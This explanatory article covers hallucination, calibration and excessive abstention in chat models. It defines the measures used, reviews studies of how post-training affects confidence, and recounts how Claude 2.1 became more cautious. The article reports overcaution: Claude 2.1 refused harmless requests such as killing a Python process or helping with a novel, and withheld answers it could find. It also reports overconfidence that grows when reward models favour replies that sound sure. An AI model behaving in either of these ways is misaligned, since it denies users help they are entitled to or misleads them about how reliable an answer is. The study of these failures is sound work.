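# Confident errors and excessive caution in deployed language models

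## Wrong answers, unneeded caution and how each is measured

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that generate text. These assistants can fail in two ways when asked factual questions. They may state a falsehood as confidently as they state the truth. They may also decline to answer, or qualify the answer too heavily, when they could have answered correctly. A model that declined every question would never state a falsehood, and changes that reduce false statements often add needless refusals.

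Suppose someone asks in which year the chemist Dorothy Hodgkin won the Nobel Prize. The right answer is 1964. Here are four invented replies:

- "Dorothy Hodgkin won the Nobel Prize in 1962."
- "Probably 1964, though I may be wrong."
- "I don't know," from a model that would have named a wrong year if it had to answer.
- "I don't know," from a model that would have named 1964 if it had to answer.

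The reply "1962" is a *hallucination*, a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. It may also be a sign of *overconfidence*, confidence, stated or implied, that exceeds how often the model is right. One wrong reply is not enough to tell, because even a model that is right 95% of the time is sometimes wrong. "Probably" and "I may be wrong" are *hedges*, wording that weakens a claim, and here the claim is correct. "I don't know" is an *abstention*, in which the model declines to answer on the grounds that it does not know. If the model would have answered correctly, the abstention is an *over-abstention*. Saying that a model "knows" the year means only that it gives the right one when it has to answer.

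An abstention looks the same whether or not the model could have answered correctly, so a researcher who wants to tell the two cases apart has to get an answer out of the model some other way. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked several models 1,000 questions, each with four options that included the right answer. The models could not decline in the first round, but in the second they got the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. If a model abstained on a question it had answered correctly in the first round, that looks like an over-abstention, though the first answer may have been a lucky guess, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

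A model commits a *safety over-refusal* when it refuses a harmless request it could answer because the request resembles a harmful one. For example, it may not explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program because the word suggests violence. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists three grounds for declining: the question has no clear answer, the model does not know it, or answering would conflict with human values such as safety. The survey calls all of these abstention. Using the word only for lack of knowledge is more useful for diagnosis, because reducing safety over-refusals requires teaching the model what is dangerous, which has little to do with what it knows. The difference matters less to users, because either kind of refusal can appear as "I can't help with that", often with no reason given, and leaves them without an answer.

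Developers train a chat model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. It picks up spelling and grammar because they follow patterns. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, but a model that has never seen the date can still complete the sentence with a plausible one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound for an idealised version of this case. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Post-training* covers all later training, including fine-tuning on examples of good replies and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Developers use this stage to turn the text predictor into an assistant and to try to teach it when to abstain, but models do not always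 learn this. When Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

### Three things called confidence

People use "confidence" to refer to three different measures of a language model. The first is the probability the model assigns to an answer, such as option B on a multiple-choice question. Researchers can read this off because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The second is the model's reply when asked how sure it is, such as "80%". The third is whether the model answers or abstains. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that these measures are not interchangeable, and add that users see only the text, not the probabilities.

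Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Later, each model saw its own answer again and chose whether to send it to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran then measured how well the models' internal probabilities and the confidence they stated in words separated right answers from wrong ones. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. Internal probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, while stated confidence scored between 0.53 and 0.65, not far above chance.

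Stated confidence predicted whether the model would later commit to an answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Its AUROC was typically 0.13 higher for the choice than for correctness, while for internal probability the two were nearly equal. Such a gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of being right, provided the model abstained whenever that figure fell below a cut-off. To test this, Kumaran removed from stated confidence the part it shared with internal probability. What remained still predicted abstention but had almost no relation to correctness. The test uses internal probability as an approximate measure of the evidence behind an answer. Still, a model's stated confidence seems to reflect how ready it is to stand by an answer at least as much as how likely the answer is to be true.

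Hedges are also a weak guide to which answers are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but a reader who discarded them all would lose many correct answers and still be left with many wrong ones.

### Calibration

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers that a model gives at 70% confidence, about 70% are right. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over answers grouped by confidence, with larger groups counting for more. Take 100 invented answers from one model:

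| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 15 points |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is (40 × 15 + 40 × 0 + 20 × 10) / 100, or 8 percentage points. This figure doesn't show that the model is overconfident in the top row and underconfident in the bottom one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that it also depends on where the researcher sets the boundaries between groups.

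A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The model in the table is right 72 times in 100. If it attached "72%" to every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could use the number to decide which answers to check. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked by confidence, so it doesn't detect miscalibration. The answers in the table have an AUROC of 0.60 (with ties counted as half). Relabeling the three rows as 80%, 70% and 60% would reduce the calibration error to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.60.

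### Scoring a hundred questions

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A answers every question and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers out of all questions | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 60% | 83% |
| Hallucination rate: wrong answers out of all responses that were not correct | 40/40 = 100% | 10/50 = 20% |
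| Net score: percentage right minus percentage wrong | 20 | 40 |

Model A does better on accuracy but worse on every other measure. The *hallucination rate* follows the definition in the benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Model A's 100% means that it gave a wrong answer whenever it lacked the right one, not that everything it writes is false. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the other would also score 100%.

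The hallucination rate can also fall when a model becomes less useful. Suppose Model B became more timid and abstained on ten questions that it now gets right. It would have 40 right, 10 wrong and 50 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would fall from 20% to about 17%, although it would make just as many false statements and help fewer people. Its *net score*, which counts abstentions as zero, would drop from 40 to 30. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

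None of these measures counts over-abstentions directly. Wen and colleagues describe an "over-conservativeness score", the share of answerable questions on which a model abstains, but it includes both sensible and needless abstentions. If A and B have the same knowledge and differ only in willingness to answer, over-abstentions can be counted by checking A's answers to the questions B skipped. A got 10 of those 40 questions right and 30 wrong, so B's caution prevented 30 errors and lost 10 correct answers.

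### When answering pays

Was that a good exchange? It depends on how bad an error is. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer lose L points, the *error penalty*. If the chance of being right is p, then answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores zero, only if the probability of being correct, p, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. This fraction is the *answering threshold*, t. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so guessing always raises the expected score. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, which the net score uses, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9.

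Model A scores 60 − 40L and model B scores 50 − 10L, so they tie when L is one third. This corresponds to a threshold of 25%, which is also how often A was right on the 40 disputed questions. A is the better model when the penalty for an error is less than a third of a point, and B is better when it is more. Kalai and colleagues observed in 2025 that there is generally no single best model if a test doesn't state the penalty. As a remedy, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose the *open rubric*, a test question that includes the scoring for right answers, errors and abstentions.

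The trade-off predates chatbots. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow analysed it for pattern-recognition systems, such as machines that read printed pages, in a paper that Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). A machine that could reject a doubtful character made fewer mistakes, but "some would-be correct recognitions are also converted into rejects". Chow had published the best rule in 1957, which is to reject whenever the probability of the likeliest reading falls below a threshold set by the penalties for errors and rejections. Under the scoring used here, that threshold is L/(1 + L). In the 1970 paper, Chow also showed how many correct readings are lost for each error removed, a number that rises with the threshold. For a machine that already rejects everything below 50%, two more rejections remove about one error and lose one correct reading. At 75%, removing one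 error takes about four rejections, three of them of correct readings, and at 90% it takes about ten.

Chow's rule assumes that the machine's probabilities are accurate, but those of language models often are not. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 75%, and the answers to which the model assigns 75% are right only half the time. The model will answer too often, and the developer could not tell why from the threshold alone.

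### Moving the threshold, or telling known from unknown

A developer who wants fewer errors can make the model abstain more readily. The developer can also try to improve the signal the model uses to decide whether to answer, so that it abstains on the questions it would get wrong and answers the rest. Both changes lower the error count, but they differ in how many over-abstentions they cause. The table below compares Models A and B with two more invented models. All four would get 60 of the 100 questions right if required to answer them all.

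| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Over-abstentions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| B: abstains when in doubt | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Stricter B: abstains at slight doubt | 30 | 2 | 68 | 30 | 28 |
| C: better signal, as many abstentions as B | 56 | 4 | 40 | 4 | 52 |

Errors fall and over-abstentions rise from A to B to the stricter B. These three models lie on one curve and differ only in their threshold. Model C lies on a better curve. It makes fewer errors than B and also withholds fewer correct answers. It has learned no new facts, but it distinguishes more accurately between questions it can answer correctly and questions it can't.

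Psychologists have a standard way to put numbers on this distinction, signal detection theory, which grew out of experiments on how people pick out faint signals from noise. Call it a hit when a model abstains on a question it would have got wrong, and a false alarm when it abstains on one it would have got right. Let z turn each rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 1.64. Then

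d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

measures *discrimination*, how well the model separates the two kinds of question, while

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

is the *criterion*, which records how much doubt it takes before the model abstains. Model B and its stricter version both have a d′ of 1.64, but c drops from 0.15 to −0.82. Model C has nearly the same criterion as B, at 0.11, and a d′ of 2.78. AUROC cannot replace this pair of numbers because, as *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains, two models with the same AUROC can have very different criteria and need different repairs.

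Real models show the same pattern. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies the two formulas to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks, deciding whether to act or hold back. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, d′ barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer generation was more willing to act and about as good as the older one at recognising when it should not. Safety refusals seem to behave similarly. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) states its finding in its title. A system prompt is the standing instruction that a developer places ahead of the user's messages. The finding suggests that telling a model to be careful changes how often it refuses more than it improves its choice of what to refuse.

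A change in confidence can also change how often a model abstains, even if its threshold stays the same. When Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B, raising its confidence made it abstain less and lowering its confidence made it abstain more. Most of the effect came from a shift in confidence between "abstain" and the real answers, rather than from a change in how the model used that confidence. For the person asking, the result is much the same as moving the threshold, because a general boost to confidence adds no information about which answers are likely to be right.

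Improving discrimination seems to require training on correct decisions. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), also about when models act, researchers trained four models to imitate copies of themselves that had been artificially pushed towards or away from acting. This moved the criterion but did not significantly change discrimination. Training on labels that gave the correct decision for each case did raise discrimination, but it also moved the criterion, so both changes can contribute to a fall in errors after such training.

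## GPT-4 before and after tuning: what happened to calibration

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model, in March 2023. The accompanying *GPT-4 Technical Report* includes two plots comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy, one before post-training and one after. GPT-4 has since been superseded, but researchers still cite the plots as the standard evidence that turning a text predictor into an assistant can damage its calibration.

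OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each question had four options labelled A to D, and OpenAI recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter as the next piece of text. It then grouped the options by probability and counted how many in each group were right. The pretrained model was almost perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points. After post-training, the error on the same questions was 0.074, or 7.4 points.

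On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the pretrained GPT-4 averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. Post-training seems to have left the model's knowledge roughly unchanged but altered the probabilities it assigned to answers. OpenAI did not explain why, and it described the training only in outline, so readers cannot tell from the plots which step made calibration worse.

The 7.4-point calibration error is also smaller than it would be under another common method, because the plots cover all four options and not just the one the model would choose. A model that always puts 100% on one option and is right 75% of the time has a calibration error of 25 points if only the chosen options are counted. With all four options, the error is 12.5 points, because three quarters of the entries are options at 0%, and about 92% of those are wrong.

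GPT-4's probabilities could still be informative. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested it on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence.

### What pretrained models know about their own accuracy

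At least one earlier model was also well calibrated before tuning. A year before GPT-4, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and calibration generally improved with size. The researchers then replaced the last option with "none of the above", which is about as close as an ordinary multiple-choice test comes to letting a model reject every answer offered. Accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

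The models also answered open questions and then judged whether their own answers were true. The probability they assigned to "true" was used as their confidence. This confidence was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples, and typically sat near 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall.

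Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether a model can tell if it knows an answer before giving one. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The trained model's predictions separated known from unknown with an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.62 on school mathematics and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage, not far above chance. Its predictions on unfamiliar tasks were also mostly too low, so using them to decide when the model should abstain would have made it decline many questions it could have answered.

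Most of this work concerned pretrained models, but the researchers also ran a quick check on one trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model then trains to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The tuned model looked badly miscalibrated. Raising the *temperature* setting from 1 to 2.5, which flattens the model's probabilities, largely fixed this on three tests.

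At temperature T, each probability p becomes p^(1/T), and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives four options 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. At a temperature of 2.5, these become about 68%, 11%, 11% and 11%. The most likely option stays the same, so a model that always picks it gets exactly as many questions right as before. The adjustment adds no knowledge, so its success suggests that tuning had mostly exaggerated the model's confidence and left much of the underlying signal intact. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that this kind of adjustment could not undo.

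### From letters to free-form answers

The GPT-4 test used multiple-choice questions and gave the model no way to abstain or hedge. Chat users rarely ask questions in that format. In free text, the model's probability is spread over every possible wording of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A long reply may also contain a dozen claims, some right and some wrong. The two plots therefore do not show how often ChatGPT told its users something false, or whether it sounded sure when it did.

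Asking the same question many times can avoid the problem of wording. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies name Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. They ran more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, with models of many sizes from four families. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, but many of the tuned models were poorly calibrated and typically overconfident.

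So the pattern in GPT-4's plots extends beyond lettered options, at least to short factual answers. Models can also lose calibration in other ways. When pretrained models reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems before answering, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often not much more common than the other answers.

### How rewards push probabilities towards certainty

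Why would a pretrained model be calibrated at all, given that nobody trains it to be? Take a group of questions that a model cannot tell apart. On 60% of them answer A is right, and on the other 40% answer B is right. The model gives A a probability of x and B the rest. In pretraining, the penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so the average penalty here is

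−0.6 log x − 0.4 log(1 − x).

The penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%, and pretraining tends to remove errors such as giving it 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version: a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of its confidence levels would lower the penalty. Their results are consistent with real pretraining finding all the easy adjustments, but this remains an assumption.

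Now suppose that the developer switches to reinforcement learning and gives 1 point for each right answer. The average reward is

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x,

which is highest when x is 1. The best policy is to answer A every time. Accuracy rises from 52%, which is what a model gets by picking A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, to 60%. But the model now gives A a probability of 100%, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 40 points. It has become more accurate and more overconfident through the same change.

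Real training usually stops short of this extreme, and developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but training still pushes the model in the same direction. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model, has a similar effect for a slightly different reason. Its score depends on how much more likely the better reply has become, relative to the worse one, since training began. The score does not depend on whether a reply's probability matches how often it is right.

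These arguments concern the probabilities inside the model, but a separate cause affects what the model writes. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models tend to give higher scores to replies that state high confidence, regardless of quality. A chat model trained on such scores can score higher by sounding sure, even if its answers get no better. This bias could explain why models state higher confidence after RLHF than before it.

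The researchers proposed two fixes. One trains the reward model on replies with confidence scores, so that it learns to favour high confidence in good replies and low confidence in bad ones. The other leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts the reward during reinforcement learning by comparing each reply's score with a running average of earlier scores. In tests on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both reduced calibration error while keeping accuracy close to that of ordinary RLHF. Neither needs extra answer keys, but this means that confidence is tied to how the reward model scores a reply, and a reward model can give a persuasive falsehood a high score.

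### The same answer from the model and from a user

Three studies from 2026 try to isolate what harms calibration in newer models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) first repeated the GPT-4 comparison on six open models, two each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Like OpenAI, they used MMLU and counted all four options. They tested each tuned model twice, once with a plain prompt and once with the chat format, the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's.

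The six pretrained models averaged 68.1% accuracy and a calibration error of 6.2 points. Tuning raised accuracy to 71.8% and the error to 19.3 points. Adding the chat format raised them to 72.9% and 22.0 points, so most of the increase in error came from tuning rather than the chat format. The increase varied widely between models. The error rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points in Llama 3.1 70B, but from 6.2 to 42.1 in Gemma 3 4B.

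The researchers then placed a single answer in either the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or the user's turn, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. They tested each of the four options both ways, including the wrong ones. The tuned models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The average difference was 15.8 points when the researchers read confidence from the probability of the word "true", 18.1 points when the model stated a percentage, and 26.8 points when it chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, showed smaller differences in the same direction, from 7.6 to 22.2 points.

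Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in the user's answer than in its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest instead that a model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence for that answer. The prompts that asked for a percentage were not perfectly matched, since one used "your answer" and the other "the answer". But the gap also appeared with the other methods, and on both open and multiple-choice questions.

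The repair is to present the model's answer as if a user had written it, then ask the model for a confidence rating. Compared with asking about the model's own answer, this lowered calibration error by 9.8 to 26.1 points on average, depending on the method. It does not reduce accuracy, because the answer is already fixed, and it requires a second query but no retraining.

Moving an answer from the assistant's turn to the user's turn may not improve the model's judgement much, however. Confidence in "own" answers was higher whether they were right or wrong, so the move lowers confidence across the board, which is closer to changing the threshold than to telling known from unknown. Some excess confidence also remains. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidence in them should add up to 100%, but the average total was between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn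 and still between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's turn.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable mathematics

Developers don't need a reward model to train a language model on mathematics problems, because a program can check the final answer. This kind of reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's confidence during such training. Before doing any training of their own, they tested a range of existing models on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. Every model had a calibration error above 30 points, almost all of it from overconfidence.

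They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, in which the model writes several solutions to the same problem and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The model's average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%, while its accuracy on five sets of competition problems rose from 49.0% to 60.4%.

Whether tuning hurt GPT-4's calibration depends on the measure. The ordinary calibration error fell from 31.1 to 24.8 points, because a more accurate model has less room to be overconfident. Ma and colleagues therefore also report an error restricted to groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy, and this rose from 31.2 to 36.2 points. The restricted error is larger than the ordinary one, which their printed formula does not allow, so they probably averaged over the overconfident groups alone. AUROC, which does not depend on this choice, fell from 0.80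 to 0.75, so the model's confidence became somewhat less useful for identifying its wrong answers. These results are evidence of harm, but they are more mixed than the paper's phrase "calibration degeneration" implies.

The paper gives a reason to expect that the obvious remedy, adding a penalty for miscalibration to the reward, would reduce accuracy. A model tends to have higher confidence in its right solutions than in its wrong ones, so a training step that makes right solutions more likely also raises average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, better calibration requires lower confidence, so the two goals push the same parameters in opposite directions.

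The researchers' own fix, DCPO, separates the goals of accuracy and calibration. The model writes its solution, then a marker, then a number for its confidence. The reward for being right affects only the training of the solution, and the reward for calibration affects only the training of the number. The calibration reward is higher the closer the number is to a target that combines whether this solution was right with the share of the eight solutions to the same problem that were right. The share matters because one right answer may be luck, whereas six out of eight is a fair estimate of the model's chances.

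The table gives averages over the five problem sets when the model must state its confidence. RLCR is an earlier method that puts a calibration penalty into a single shared reward.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 46.4% | 43.5 points |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 37.2 points |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 13.9 points |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 12.8 points |

Under GRPO, the model was more accurate when it did not have to state its confidence, reaching the 60.4% mentioned above. RLCR's accuracy was about four points below that figure. DCPO's was no lower on average, though it was slightly behind on three of the five sets. DCPO also seems to improve discrimination. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.56 after GRPO and 0.91 after DCPO. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The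 main limit is that the method needs questions with checkable answers, which are common in mathematics and programming but rare in ordinary conversation.

### Does all post-training harm calibration?

Some researchers describe the damage as general. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call poor calibration after preference training "a universal issue". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense go further with the heading "Post-Training Degrades Calibration", although part of their explanation is that benchmarks reward guessing. Comparing a pretrained model with its finished chat version cannot settle whether the damage is general, because the chat version has usually gone through several kinds of training.

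If the argument about penalties and rewards is right, *supervised fine-tuning* should harm calibration less than other kinds of tuning, because it trains a model on example replies with the same word-by-word penalty as pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the pretrained model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

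*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes a more detailed comparison. The researchers applied supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO to separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a finished chat model. Each copy was trained for 1,600 steps on data from the same seven tasks, which included news classification, school mathematics and trivia. The data also included examples in which the model had to say whether its own answer was right. For classification tasks, the researchers took confidence from the probabilities of the possible labels. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

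| Further training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 16.3 points | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 3.4 points | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5 points | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 points | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning did far better than the other two methods on calibration. Its higher AUROC shows that it also made the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, rather than only rescaling it. But the table does not support the paper's statement that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". Both reduced the calibration error a little, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning, so most of the harm may have been done before the experiment started. The experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning can improve a tuned model's calibration,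 but it does not show that reinforcement learning damaged it.

The conditions also favoured the repair, because the researchers had trained the model on the tasks they later used to test it and, for some of those tasks, had trained it to judge its own answers. It is unclear whether the improvement would carry over to new kinds of question. Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained predictor did much worse on most other tasks, which is a reason for doubt.

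Supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration. Vicuna, an early chat model, was made by supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama on people's conversations with ChatGPT. On MMLU, its average confidence was 76%, against 58% for Llama, though their accuracy was almost the same, at 59% and 58%. The word-by-word penalty trains a model to match whatever data it is given. Training on correct answers to the kind of question the model will face should make its probabilities track how often it is right, but training on another model's fluent, assured replies may teach it their confidence without the knowledge behind it. Post-training therefore does not always harm calibration. Rewards push towards overconfidence in a way that the word-by-word penalty does not, but the choice of examples matters too.

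### What the repair costs and what it buys

Xie and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning raised average accuracy, but on trivia questions without supporting documents, the task closest to a user asking for a fact, accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.5%. Accuracy can fall much further if the training examples are badly chosen. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the original worked solutions from a set of school mathematics problems, which were written in a style different from the model's own, its accuracy on such problems dropped from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they instead had the model write solutions itself and trained it only on those that reached the right answer, accuracy was 94.6%.

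A repair that takes less computation is to blend the tuned model's parameters with those of its pretrained ancestor. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that one such blend for Llama 3.1 8B cut the calibration error on a set of hard exam questions from 19.1 to 6.4 points, with accuracy unchanged at 37.7%. But the blend was much less useful as an assistant, scoring 39.2 on a test of following instructions, compared with 73.0 for the tuned model.

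Good calibration can greatly help a developer who wants to set a confidence threshold for answering. Before the repair, Qwen3-4B's confidence in its trivia answers was nearly always close to 0% or 100%. GRPO did not help. Afterwards, one tenth of the answers had an average confidence of about 1%, although 44% of them were right. A rule that withheld low-confidence answers would have withheld those correct answers too. After supervised fine-tuning, the corresponding tenth had an average confidence of 46% and was again right 44% of the time.

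Xie and colleagues tried a similar rule, but their model looked up documents instead of abstaining when its confidence fell below the threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions that led to a search from only 25% to 31% with the original chat model, compared with 2% to 84% with the repaired model.

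## Claude 2.1 and Claude 3: fewer false statements, then fewer refusals

Xie and colleagues used a confidence threshold outside the model to trigger a search. A developer can also train the model itself to be cautious. Anthropic gave an early public account of the result in *Introducing Claude 2.1* (21 November 2023), which accompanied the model's release. The company reported that Claude 2.1 made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0 on a set of hard factual questions.

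Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* describes a test of 150 open-ended questions, many so obscure that the company did not expect a language model to get them right. The scoring therefore separated wrong answers from admissions of uncertainty. When asked for Bolivia's fifth most populous city, a model was marked incorrect if it named Montero and uncertain if it said it was not sure. Claude 2.1 was significantly more likely than Claude 2.0 to admit uncertainty instead of giving a wrong answer.

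Claude 2.1 was an update rather than a new base model, so it probably had about the same knowledge as Claude 2.0. If so, most of the fall in errors came from declining to answer more often. The halving does not show whether Claude 2.1 had become better at identifying its unreliable answers or only declined more often in general, withholding right answers too. The text of the announcement and the appendix covers errors and demurrals, but not how many right answers the model withheld.

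A test of document reading shows Claude 2.1's excessive caution more clearly. The tester hides one sentence in a very long text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. Claude 2.1 scored 27% on Anthropic's version. In December, Willison (2023) noted that the score rose to 98% when Anthropic began the reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". Those words give no clue to the answer, so the model could already find the sentence in nearly every case, and most of its failures were over-abstentions or close to it.

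AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had trained Claude 2.1 on data meant to reduce inaccuracies. Some of this data taught the model not to answer from a document that lacked enough information. The company believed that this had made the model less willing to rely on a sentence that looked out of place. The problem did not appear when the sentence belonged naturally to the text. Some of this caution is defensible, since a stray remark in a legal file may not be reliable, but the model had learned to hold back when the document contained the answer.

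### Right, wrong and unsure answers from Claude 3

Anthropic released the Claude 3 models, called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus in increasing order of capability, in March 2024. This time it also reported correct answers. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) sorts replies into correct, incorrect and unsure, and acknowledges that a model that often says it doesn't know will also say so in some borderline cases where it would have been correct.

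The company used about 60 easier questions, such as who created Esperanto and when, to check that its models were not declining to answer too often. All the models scored nearly perfectly, so their caution did not extend to well-known facts. The check cannot detect excessive caution on borderline questions, where it is most likely.

On 100 obscure questions, Opus got 46.5% right, almost twice Claude 2.1's share, and gave fewer wrong answers. On questions with several parts, the share of right answers rose from 43.8% to 62.8%, while the share of wrong ones fell by about half. Changing only the threshold for answering would have moved both shares in the same direction. But Opus was also more capable, and a more capable model makes fewer errors even if it is no better at identifying which questions it can't answer correctly.

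The figures for the multi-part questions allow a rough separation of the two effects. Replies that were not correct fell by a third, from 56.2% of the total for Claude 2.1 to 37.2% for Opus. Wrong answers fell by half, so the hallucination rate, which is the share of not-correct replies that were wrong, fell by about a quarter. When Opus lacked the right answer, it therefore admitted this somewhat more often than Claude 2.1 did. These totals don't show whether it judged its own knowledge better or was more cautious. Anthropic wrote that too many of the remaining errors should have been "unsure" replies, although its scoring also counted clearly hedged wrong answers as wrong.

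### Refusing to kill a Python process

Users of Claude 2.1 had meanwhile complained about a different kind of refusal. Within weeks of its release, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News was titled "Claude 2.1 Refuses to kill a Python process" (a running program). In its March 2024 announcement, as reproduced by AIwire (2024), Anthropic acknowledged that earlier Claude models "often made unnecessary refusals". It had also used feedback from customers and users to collect harmless requests that Claude 2.1 tended to refuse. In one example, Claude 2.1 declined on ethical grounds to help with a science fiction novel, and Opus outlined a structure for it.

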